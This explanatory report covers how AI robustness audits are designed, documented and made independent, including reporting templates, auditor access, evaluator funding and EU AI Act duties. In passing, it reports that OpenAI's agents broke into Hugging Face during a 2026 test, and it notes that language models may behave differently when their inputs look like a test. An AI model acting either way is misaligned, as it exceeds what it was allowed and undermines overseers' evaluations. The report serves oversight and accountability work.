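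Every requirement in this survey got at least 71.9% agreement, with the lowest figure for the one on deciding which stakeholders to involve most. Practitioners are unlikely to object to the idea that an audit should check the quality of its data, and Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that such desirable-sounding statements may attract favourable answers. Respondents also had to rate 43 statements and may have grown tired. Their comments were more critical than their ratings. Several wanted lighter demands for low-risk systems, and one complained that the list mixed up auditing with engineering.

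The sample is another weakness. The researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, received 143 replies (8.3%) and discarded 15 as inconsistent or meaningless. More than half of the remaining 128 respondents were between 18 and 24 years old. About 81% had some experience of assessing or auditing robustness, but no more than three years, and only a third said they had taken part in robustness auditing or assessment as such. Nobody rated the requirement on outside suppliers, which two respondents suggested during the survey. The literature search covered only papers that mentioned practitioners or similar groups along with interviews or surveys, so it may have missed purely technical work. The accounting and consulting firm Deloitte paid for part of the research, though the researchers say it had no role in the design, the analysis or the decision to publish.

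Most importantly, nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit, or checked whether two auditors who follow them would reach similar conclusions about the same system. The study is decent evidence that the list covers nearly everything researchers and practitioners think of, but not that a report with all 44 items is more accurate than one with 20.

The researchers published their own supporting records, which link each requirement to the passages in the literature that led to it. A reader who doubts a requirement can trace it to those passages, much as the auditor traced the 88.0%.

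### What the existing templates add

Someone who has to write a robustness report can borrow from several templates, most of them designed for other purposes.

According to McCaslin and colleagues, model cards are the most widely adopted documentation format. A team led by Margaret Mitchell proposed them in 2019, asking developers to state the model's intended use and to break down its results by groups of people, instruments such as cameras, and conditions such as lighting. A developer who followed that advice would have noticed the weak weld camera. IBM researchers had proposed FactSheets the year before, based on suppliers' declarations that a product conforms to a standard. A FactSheet covers a whole AI service, which may contain several models.

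AI Verify, which Singapore's government launched in 2022, consists of testing software and a checklist. The software runs technical tests, including robustness tests, and puts the results in a report with the company's answers to questions about its procedures. It's the only template here with its own robustness tests, but the company still has to decide which results are good enough.

Staufer and colleagues based the audit card on 25 papers about evaluation. Its checklist has six headings: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they evaluated it, what access and resources they had, what safeguards protected the integrity of the process, and how the audit was reviewed. Under each heading, authors should give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. The card can be a separate document or a section of an existing report. It works for robustness almost unchanged, because most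 of its questions concern the circumstances of the test. It covers results in much less detail and refers authors to other guidance for them.

STREAM covers results in far more detail. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it, after consulting 23 experts, for tests of whether a model knows enough chemistry or biology to help someone build a weapon. At most 23 of its 28 criteria apply to any one test, because some are only for human graders, others are only for automated ones, and the rules for comparison scores depend on whether people took the test.

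A weld plant would need to adapt STREAM's criteria somewhat before using them. STREAM calls for a sample question and answer, and the plant could show one photograph before and after blurring, with the classifier's response. STREAM also calls for results from people on the same test. If human inspectors are right about only 89% of the blurred photographs (an invented figure), the 90% pass mark is higher than people can reach, and readers of the report should know that. STREAM also asks authors to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. The equivalent in a robustness report is the pass mark. A report on a chat model can use STREAM's question about which protections were active without changing it.

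Two of STREAM's less obvious criteria would improve almost any report. Authors should say how long they had to interpret the results before the product's release and whether anyone involved disagreed with the interpretation. The auditor would want to talk to an engineer who thought the weak camera should have stopped the release, for example.

| Template | Made for | What it adds | Changes needed for a robustness report |
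|---|---|---|---|
| Model cards | General description of a model | Intended use, and results by group, instrument and condition | Add the pass mark, methods and links to records |
| FactSheets | General description of an AI service | A supplier's declaration that covers the whole service | Add defined test conditions and full results |
| AI Verify | Testing against a set of AI principles, including robustness | Test software and a checklist of procedures | Add a pass mark, and attacks suited to the system |
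| Audit cards | Any evaluation of an AI system | Auditors, access, payment, review and expiry | Add detailed results, findings and repairs |
| STREAM | Tests of chemical and biological knowledge | Detailed reporting of questions, scoring, settings and comparisons | Translate the criteria, and add conflicts of interest and repairs |

A plant could reasonably start with the audit card's headings, describe its methods and results at STREAM's level of detail, and then add the findings, repairs and residual risk. Both sets of researchers describe their templates as guides to good reporting, not good testing. A careless test can satisfy every item if the testers accurately report what they did carelessly, which tells the reader about the test's weaknesses.

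### What published reports leave out

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025, against the nine parts of their template. Each part got 2 points for a thorough account, 1 for a minimal one and 0 for none. The average was 0.86. They scored only the reporting, so a team could get full marks for review by admitting that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why.

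Access and resources averaged 0.35 points. Seven reports gave a minimal account of what the testers could see and how much time or computing they had, and the other 13 gave none. Integrity, which covers how the company chose and paid its auditors and whether they had conflicts of interest, averaged 0.15. Three reports earned one point each, and even those mostly described contracts with the people who provided human comparison scores. None of the 20 reports described what would make its results obsolete.

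The integrity score is perhaps a little unfair to some of the 20 reports. Several are developers' own papers about a new model, and their authors may not have thought of themselves as auditors whom anyone had to select. But the seven reports from Apollo Research, METR and the British and American government institutes also scored zero for integrity, and readers need to know how outside evaluators were selected.

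The scores also varied within Google DeepMind, whose four documents averaged 1.00, 0.67, 0.56 and 1.44, in order of publication, so the company could evidently write fuller reports than it sometimes did. An evaluation developer at a large AI company told the researchers that authors leave out details about evaluators because they lack time or believe the technical details are enough to show the quality of the work.

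*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) assessed in detail three reports from April to June 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of 23 STREAM criteria, 16 were each met at least in part by one or more of the reports, eight of them in full. No report met the other seven even in part. These include giving a sample question, fully describing how the testers got the model to perform at its best, and stating what result would overturn the conclusion.

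Figures for individual tests were lower than the combined figure. The best-documented tests in the Gemini report met 5 of the 19 applicable criteria, at least in part. The best figures for the other two were 11 of 23 for Claude Opus 4 and 11 of 20 for o3, though the o3 figure covers only the tests that Reed and colleagues single out. The reports also had different gaps. On a test of virology skills that all three companies used in some form, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while the other two gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals, so each company could have improved its report by copying from its competitors.

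The same virology test shows how a missing detail can mislead readers. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. But OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On a harder version, in which the model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio, which helped to develop the test, recommends the harder version, but it published that recommendation only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it. OpenAI stated which version it had used, but not that an easier version might hide a difference between the models. A blur test could mislead in the same way if the blur were so mild that every classifier scored 99%.

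Reed and colleagues picked companies whose reports were already among the most detailed, so their counts probably make the industry's reporting look more detailed than it is. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, but they reduced the room for bias by having two people assess most of the tests separately and by inviting the companies to object. Both surveys concern general-purpose AI models, and neither includes a report published after June 2025. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about what an industrial supplier would put in a robustness report today, but they show which parts authors tend to omit when they aren't required to include them.

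### Confidential details

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some details private. A working attack in a public report helps attackers. Published test questions can end up in training data, which makes the test less reliable. A supplier may also not want its rivals to know how it trained its classifier.

These reasons don't apply to most of what the surveys found missing. A company doesn't help attackers by disclosing that the testers had three weeks, could not see inside the model and worked for a fixed fee. If the fee is sensitive, the authors can withhold the amount and still say who paid. They can also describe the testers' backgrounds as a group, as Staufer and colleagues suggest, without naming anyone.

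When a detail really is sensitive, writers can redact it by removing it from the public version and marking the place. Staufer and colleagues point out that this is simple and has plenty of precedent. A mark such as "settings removed, two paragraphs, security reasons" lets readers know what to ask for, which they couldn't know if the report were shortened silently. Reed and colleagues argue that a company can usually publish one test question with the dangerous parts blacked out and still show what kind of task it was. Their example is a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons in Anthropic's report. Without a sample, readers can't tell whether the questions call for facts or for planning.

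McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company give any details it still leaves out to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. When Reed and colleagues scored the three reports, they were willing to count an item as present if the company had withheld it for security reasons and supplied such a statement. In a robustness report, the company could publish that testers got past a safeguard on 40 of 50 requests after 60 hours of work (invented figures) and give the attack itself only to the institute.

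The third party should make clear in its statement what it did, because "We have read the full methods section" is much weaker than "we replayed the attack on the same version and it worked on 38 of the 50 requests". The company can also print the hash of the complete report in the public version, so that if there is a dispute later, the third party can show that its copy is the one the company had at the time of publication.

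## Who reads the report, and with what access and independence

An engineer at the invented plant will read the report on the weld classifier to learn what to repair. The quality manager will use it to decide whether the production line can keep using version 1 in the meantime. An outside auditor will judge whether the evidence supports the claim, and the value of that judgement depends on what the plant lets the auditor see and who pays for the work.

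### What each reader has to decide

| Reader | Question | Decision | Parts they need most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which inputs fail, and can I reproduce the failure? | What to repair first | Findings, methods, individual results, versions |
| Risk owner | What could go wrong in use, and how often? | Accept the remaining risk, restrict the system or stop it | Summary, severity, limitations, residual risk |
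| Internal auditor | Did our own people do what the company promised? | Recommend release, or send the system back | Dated claim, validity checks, supporting records, repairs |
| External auditor | Does the evidence support the claim? | Call the claim supported, contradicted or unresolved | Claim, methods, supporting records, conflicts of interest |
| Deploying customer | Do the tested conditions match ours? | Whether to buy, and what to test on site | Intended use, conditions, exclusions, expiry |
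| Regulator | Has the company met its legal duties? | Allow, restrict or investigate the product | Full report, with records on request |
| Public | Can we believe what the company says? | Use the system, avoid it or object to it | Summary, authorship and funding, marks where someone removed text |

The risk owner, called the product owner in some companies, answers for the consequences if the system fails. At the plant this is the quality manager, who signed the claim.

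A customer often needs the test conditions more than the score, because they show what to test on site before relying on the system.

These readers don't all need the same document. Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while outsiders would get a summary or a redacted version. Whoever shortens the report may also make the results look better than they are. For example, the weld classifier is 88% accurate under heavy blur, but a customer who reads only that figure won't learn that the classifier failed.

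### The weak camera, written for three readers

Suppose the weak camera's 200 test photographs show 100 defective welds and 100 sound ones. Under blur, the classifier missed 30 of the defective welds and flagged 20 of the sound ones, which accounts for its 50 errors. The developer would need something like this:

> **Finding 2.** With motion blur at severity 3, applied before resizing, version 1 got 150 of this camera's 200 photographs right. It missed 30 of 100 defective welds and flagged 20 of 100 sound ones. Without blur, it got 190 of the same photographs right. On the other cameras, it got 1,610 of 1,800 blurred photographs right. The results file lists all 50 errors on this camera's blurred photographs, with their raw scores and random seeds. We don't know the cause, but the mounting, the lens and the number of this camera's photographs in the training data are worth checking.

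The quality manager can't do much with random seeds, and needs to know what the errors mean for the production line:

> Version 1 of the classifier does not meet the claim you signed (Finding 2). On one camera, it misses roughly three in ten defective welds in badly blurred photographs. That camera photographs about ten defective welds a day, and about one in ten of its photographs is that blurred. We therefore expect the classifier to miss two to four defective welds in blurred photographs every ten working days. The inspector may catch some of them. You can order a full inspection of every weld this camera photographs, stop using the camera, or accept the risk in writing until we have a repair.

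The external auditor needs to know how the plant reached the result and what there is to check:

> Finding 2. Before the test, the quality manager decided that a camera would pass only if the lower end of its 95% interval for accuracy was at least 80%. The classifier got 150 of this camera's 200 photographs right, or 75.0%, with an interval from 68.6% to 80.5%, so the camera fails. Its true accuracy could still be just above 80%. Plant staff who did not build the classifier ran the test. You can have the photographs before and after blurring, the results file, the counting script and the model file. Nobody has repeated the test on new photographs.

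The finding has the same number in each version, so the auditor can compare what the manager read with what the engineers read. The manager's version also relies on two figures that the blur test didn't measure, the ten defective welds a day and the one photograph in ten. The testers need a source for both, because an error in either would change the expected number of missed defects as much as an error in the test would.

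### The five stages of an internal audit

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) describes an audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. The auditors check whether a product's development met the company's declared principles, such as safety and fairness. The audit covers more than robustness because a system can work reliably and still do harm, and the paper gives the example of a reliable power plant that pollutes. The audit has five stages, and a robustness report is useful in each.

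In the first stage, scoping, the auditors establish what the product is for and who might be harmed, with as little contact with the system as possible. They then write an ethical review and an assessment of the product's effects on society. They can take the claim, the intended use and the exclusions from the robustness report. Raji and colleagues imagine two products, a photo booth that takes a picture when people smile and a tool that screens families for child abuse. An error rate that would be tolerable in the booth could be disastrous in the screening tool, so the auditors have to settle the use before they look at any scores.

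In the mapping stage, auditors identify who built the system, who makes decisions about it and how its parts fit together. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method engineers have long used in aerospace and medicine to search systematically for foreseeable failures. The report names the people who set the pass mark and ran the tests, and auditors can add its findings directly to the list of failures. Raji and colleagues want auditors to interview staff as well, since a choice such as whether to tolerate missed cases or false alarms depends on values. At the plant, an auditor could ask the quality manager why the claim treats the two errors as equally bad.

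In artifact collection, the auditor gathers the system's documents. Raji and colleagues warn that these are often scattered across teams or missing, and that the auditor sometimes has to get the product team to write them afterwards, or write them personally. The robustness report and its supporting records fill much of this gap because they already list the data's origin, the methods and the versions in one place. A document reconstructed during the audit should show when it was written, or a later reader may mistake it for a record made at the time of the original work.

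In the testing stage, the report's limitations may be more useful than its results. An internal auditor with a week at the plant would probably learn more by testing photographs that are both blurred and dark, which the report lists as untested, than by repeating the whole blur test.

In the final stage, reflection, the auditors and the product team consider what the results mean and what to do about them. They need the findings, the severity of each, any repairs and the entry for residual risk. According to Raji and colleagues, an internal audit can lead a company to abandon a product before launch, so the robustness report has to reach the auditors while that is still possible.

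### What insiders know and outsiders can say

An internal auditor can talk to the engineers, read the training data and look up why an earlier version failed. Someone who works at the plant may remember that a forklift hit the weak camera's mounting. Raji and colleagues compare internal AI auditors with internal auditors in finance, who typically have unrestricted access to records and people. External auditors of AI systems have often seen only a model's outputs, and have tended to start work after the product had affected people.

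Internal auditors are at a disadvantage because they depend on their employer. They report their findings mainly to colleagues, and a manager whose product fails may influence their budget or promotion. Raji and colleagues accept that outside experts are less exposed to such pressures. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, so it largely gives an insiders' view. However, they present internal audits as a complement to external ones and want internal audits to produce documents that outsiders can check.

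The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, advises matching an assessment's independence to its goal (CDT, 2025). By that advice, the plant's own staff should find out why the camera does badly, and the plant should hire an outside assessor if it wants to convince a customer that the repair worked.

Outside assessors also do different amounts of work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for companies that build the most capable AI models, describes "confirmatory" assessments, in which outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the conclusions follow. This takes less effort than running new tests, but the developer still chooses what is tested. The forum contrasts these with "robustness assessments", its term for assessments that use independent methods. A customer who sees that term in a supplier's material therefore can't assume that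 anyone has tested the product on degraded inputs, such as blurred photographs.

### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify access by what an auditor can see. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and studies the system's outputs. White-box access is full access to the model's inner workings, including its weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the values computed for a particular input) and the gradients that attacks rely on. It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model (train it further). Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the raw score behind each answer.

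Outside-the-box access covers material about the system: source code, training data, documentation, details of how customers use it, and the results of the company's own tests. An auditor can have this access without being able to inspect the model's internals.

For the weld classifier, each kind of access would permit a different conclusion:

| Access | Conclusion the auditor could reach | What would stay open |
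|---|---|---|
| Black-box | How accurate the classifier is on the auditor's own blurred photographs | Why one camera does worse |
| Grey-box | How many of the errors came close to the threshold | Why the scores are wrong |
| White-box | How accurate the classifier is under a strong search for harmful pixel changes | Whether a better attack exists, and what the training data contained |
| Outside-the-box | Whether training included few photographs from the weak camera, or some of the test welds | How the classifier behaves on new photographs, unless the auditor can also run it |

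Casper and colleagues give several reasons why black-box access is not enough. A system accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and tend to miss unusual failures. They also can't study the system's parts separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, an outsider may not know whether the model declined or a filter blocked it, which matters if the company later changes the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Finally, explanations of a decision that rely on outputs alone are often unreliable.

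Deeper access helps with these problems. White-box attacks are more efficient and find rare failures more reliably. Fine-tuning can reveal harmful abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show. With the training data, an auditor can check for contamination or trace a fault to its source. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) also want evaluators to study the internals of general-purpose models to uncover hidden risks and check compliance with regulations.

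*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for any informative audit. Such access gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for any type of model and carries fewer risks than deeper access, and AI systems are easy to query repeatedly. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position that black-box access is not enough. But the paper goes too far in describing black-box results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The company might give the auditor a different version from the one its customers use, and a language model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

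How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. For the claim about blur, black-box access is enough to determine whether the classifier passes on a new set of photographs. Outside-the-box access would be the most useful addition because it might explain the weak camera, while gradients would add little. Gradients matter a great deal for a claim that the classifier resists deliberate attack, because "We found no successful attack" is weak evidence from an auditor who couldn't use the strongest methods. Casper and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose what access they had in every audit.

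### Security and trade secrets

Deeper access creates risks for the company. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the product itself, and an auditor might carry details of the training method to a competitor. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google said there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to check a system's performance, such as studying its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated. Both sides have an interest in the question, since Google had code to protect and three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, whose business is evaluating models.

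Casper and colleagues answer the security objection with technical, physical and legal safeguards. The technical safeguard is an interface through which auditors can run any program on the model but can't copy its parameters. They say this "de facto white-box" access permits every white-box technique they list except copying. For physical security, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The legal safeguards have precedents in other industries where auditors handle confidential material.

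These replies deal fairly well with theft of the model, although an auditor who works through an interface still has to trust that it leads to the model in use. The replies work less well when a trade secret is evidence. If a company trained its model in an unusual way and this made the model less safe, the auditor can't explain the finding without revealing the method. A confidentiality agreement lets the auditor learn the method, but the public still won't know what it was.

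Accountants had a similar argument decades ago. Raji and colleagues recount that when companies began to automate their accounts in the 1950s, corporate auditors kept using manual procedures and audited "around the computer". In the 1970s, a fraud scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation and a new anti-corruption law pushed companies to build controls into those systems, and auditors then had to examine the systems directly.

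### Grades of assurance

Because two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. The level indicates how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve rather than grading the system, so an auditor could find with very high assurance that a system had failed.

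At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine more of the organisation.

| Level | What Brundage and colleagues say about it |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The peak of practice in January 2026, and their recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a more complete view of its risks. A near-term goal for the leading companies |
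| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible, technically or organisationally |
| AAL-4 | Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible |

The plant could grade its audits in a similar way, although the levels were not designed for weld inspection. An auditor who recalculates 88.0% from the plant's files relies more on the plant's honesty than one who supplies the photographs and watches the test. Readers would know from the grade which kind of audit they have.

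Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine a company's security, decisions and internal use of AI, because a test of one model can miss risks that arise elsewhere. A wider scope may make results less precise. Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral candidate and one of Brundage's co-authors, told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result. Brundage's other co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could expect more work if companies adopted the proposal. This doesn't make the four proposed levels wrong, but they are still only a proposal, and two of them can't yet be achieved.

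### Who pays the evaluators

The company under examination usually chooses the evaluator and signs the contract. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan has pointed out that this can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). How serious the conflict is depends partly on the evaluator's other income. An auditor can afford to lose the weld plant's contract if it provides 2% of their income, but probably not if it provides 60%.

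Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This rule is sensible but hard to meet in full, because evaluators need access that only the company can give. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

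Several proposals would reduce this dependence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) calls for a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They would also require a waiting period before people move between auditing and the industry, and a body to audit the auditors.

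A company can also pay through an intermediary. Meta uses an independent trust to fund its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, says this hasn't compromised the board's independence, but calls the dependence on Meta, the trust's only contributor, a vulnerability.

### Who approves publication

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". More than 200 researchers signed a public letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Leading AI companies then signed a one-page White House accord that included independent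 evaluation but didn't say how it should work.

The companies were less generous in private negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, published in mid-October, cites two people who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. By 8 October, one person said, Anthropic's position in some of the talks had changed.

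Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

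Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the negotiations, so readers can't check its account of them. But Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it wanted approval rights over some evaluators, and Reuters also saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but they cause more trouble here because a company may regard a fact as a trade secret while an evaluator regards it as evidence of risk.

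The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows what can happen without a veto. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report, and the two groups also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's comments. But they said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, and praised the access they eventually got.

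They also disclosed that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is probably the best evidence from the dispute that dependence on access can influence a report. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so a rule about fees alone wouldn't have removed the pressure.

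On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Under the terms reported in Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits, so this isn't white-box access in the full sense used by Casper and colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can question the redactions publicly without revealing the redacted material.

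Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can publicly challenge this |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio, the biology evaluator, is in the first tier. Anthropic will consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after SecureBio finishes reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report. Anthropic has a reasonable argument for starting slowly with people it doesn't know. But an evaluator who hopes to move to a higher tier has a reason not to annoy the company, and still needs its approval to publish. A week after the announcement, Evelyn Aswad questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful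 oversight in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (2026).

METR proposed conditions that address some of the gaps. Developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and would be open about redactions and limits on access.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Private interviews are useful only if employees feel free to speak. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He said it gave no details and put nothing in writing.

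Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property, and Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the three researchers' letter as saying that he took care to remove sensitive details from material he shared. Wang said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it afterwards.

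OpenAI denied punishing the three for raising concerns. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations and remained committed to bringing in outside assessors.

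Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, the researchers have mostly described conversations that nobody else can check, and METR declined to comment. A company needs rules about what its staff may tell outsiders, but if employees don't know what the rules allow, the careful ones will say less to an evaluator, who may never learn which transcripts are missing. The three researchers said their dismissal had already made former colleagues more cautious. A written list of what staff may discuss, agreed before the evaluators arrive, would reduce this risk and make a real breach easier to prove.

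Balesni had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements for embedded assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

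## What laws and standards require

Most arrangements between AI companies and their evaluators are voluntary. But the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the systems it classes as high-risk to make them robust and keep records of the tests. A provider is a company that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets or uses it under its own name. The act doesn't set a minimum robustness score.

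### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the act, which includes uses in biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under the EU product laws in Annex I and needs an outside assessment under those laws.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the first group and August 2027 for the second. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The new dates are from the text of 18 June, before signature, and match those in *Article 15*, a copy of the amended provision from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. The final version,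 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The regulation's first recital still gives 2 August 2027 as the date by which all the rules apply, but that is the old timetable.

A provider that lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares providers from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to delay any repair that would count as a significant change.

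The weld classifier may well fall outside the high-risk rules. Under the omnibus, an AI system is a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it is used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control. So it matters whether the welds hold a decorative panel or a car seat. Even if they hold a car seat, a lawyer could argue that software which stays in the factory is not a component of the product it inspects.

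Under the omnibus, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, including a classifier that is part of a machine. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### What Article 15 requires of robustness

The omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15. *Article 15*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision, requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Providers may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning in use, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs become future inputs.

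The act uses "robustness" in a narrower sense than most researchers do. Blur from a vibrating camera counts as a robustness problem, but adversarial examples and poisoned training data come under cybersecurity, in a separate paragraph of the same article. A provider that tests only for blur may therefore have met the robustness requirement but not the cybersecurity one. Under the omnibus, a system that meets the relevant conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, though this doesn't cover robustness problems such as blur.

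Article 15 requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover its robustness and any foreseeable circumstances that could lower either. If the weld classifier is high-risk, its provider could declare 96.0% accuracy on clean photographs but would also have to warn customers that blur could lower it.

### What the technical documentation must record

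Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must draw up technical documentation showing how the system complies. Annex IV lists the minimum contents. For testing, these include the procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, the test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. Because all reports must be included, the first report on the weld classifier, with its two failures, would belong in the file even if a later version passed. Providers must also explain why their metrics suit the system, and keep the file for ten years.

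Smaller companies can use a simplified form, which outside assessors must accept. The omnibus also requires the file to include a plan for monitoring the system after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan.

A provider that builds on somebody else's system often lacks the information to fill in such a file. When a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share its documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Component suppliers must settle similar matters with the provider in a written agreement, unless they publish the component under a free and open-source licence. This exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

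Owotogbe and colleagues point out that a provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### Who assesses conformity

In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance. For every use in Annex III except biometrics, it follows a procedure called internal control. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the act, signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product.

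A notified body is an outside organisation that a member state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. A provider of a biometric system needs one if no harmonised standards exist or if it hasn't applied them in full. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and listed in the Official Journal. Following one gives the provider a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

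For the products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, the provider follows the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment has to include robustness. Some of these laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. The omnibus keeps this option only for manufacturers that have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications (the Commission's substitute for them) covering all the AI requirements, including robustness. If neither is ready by August 2028, a manufacturer that wanted to assess its own product will have to pay for an outside assessment.

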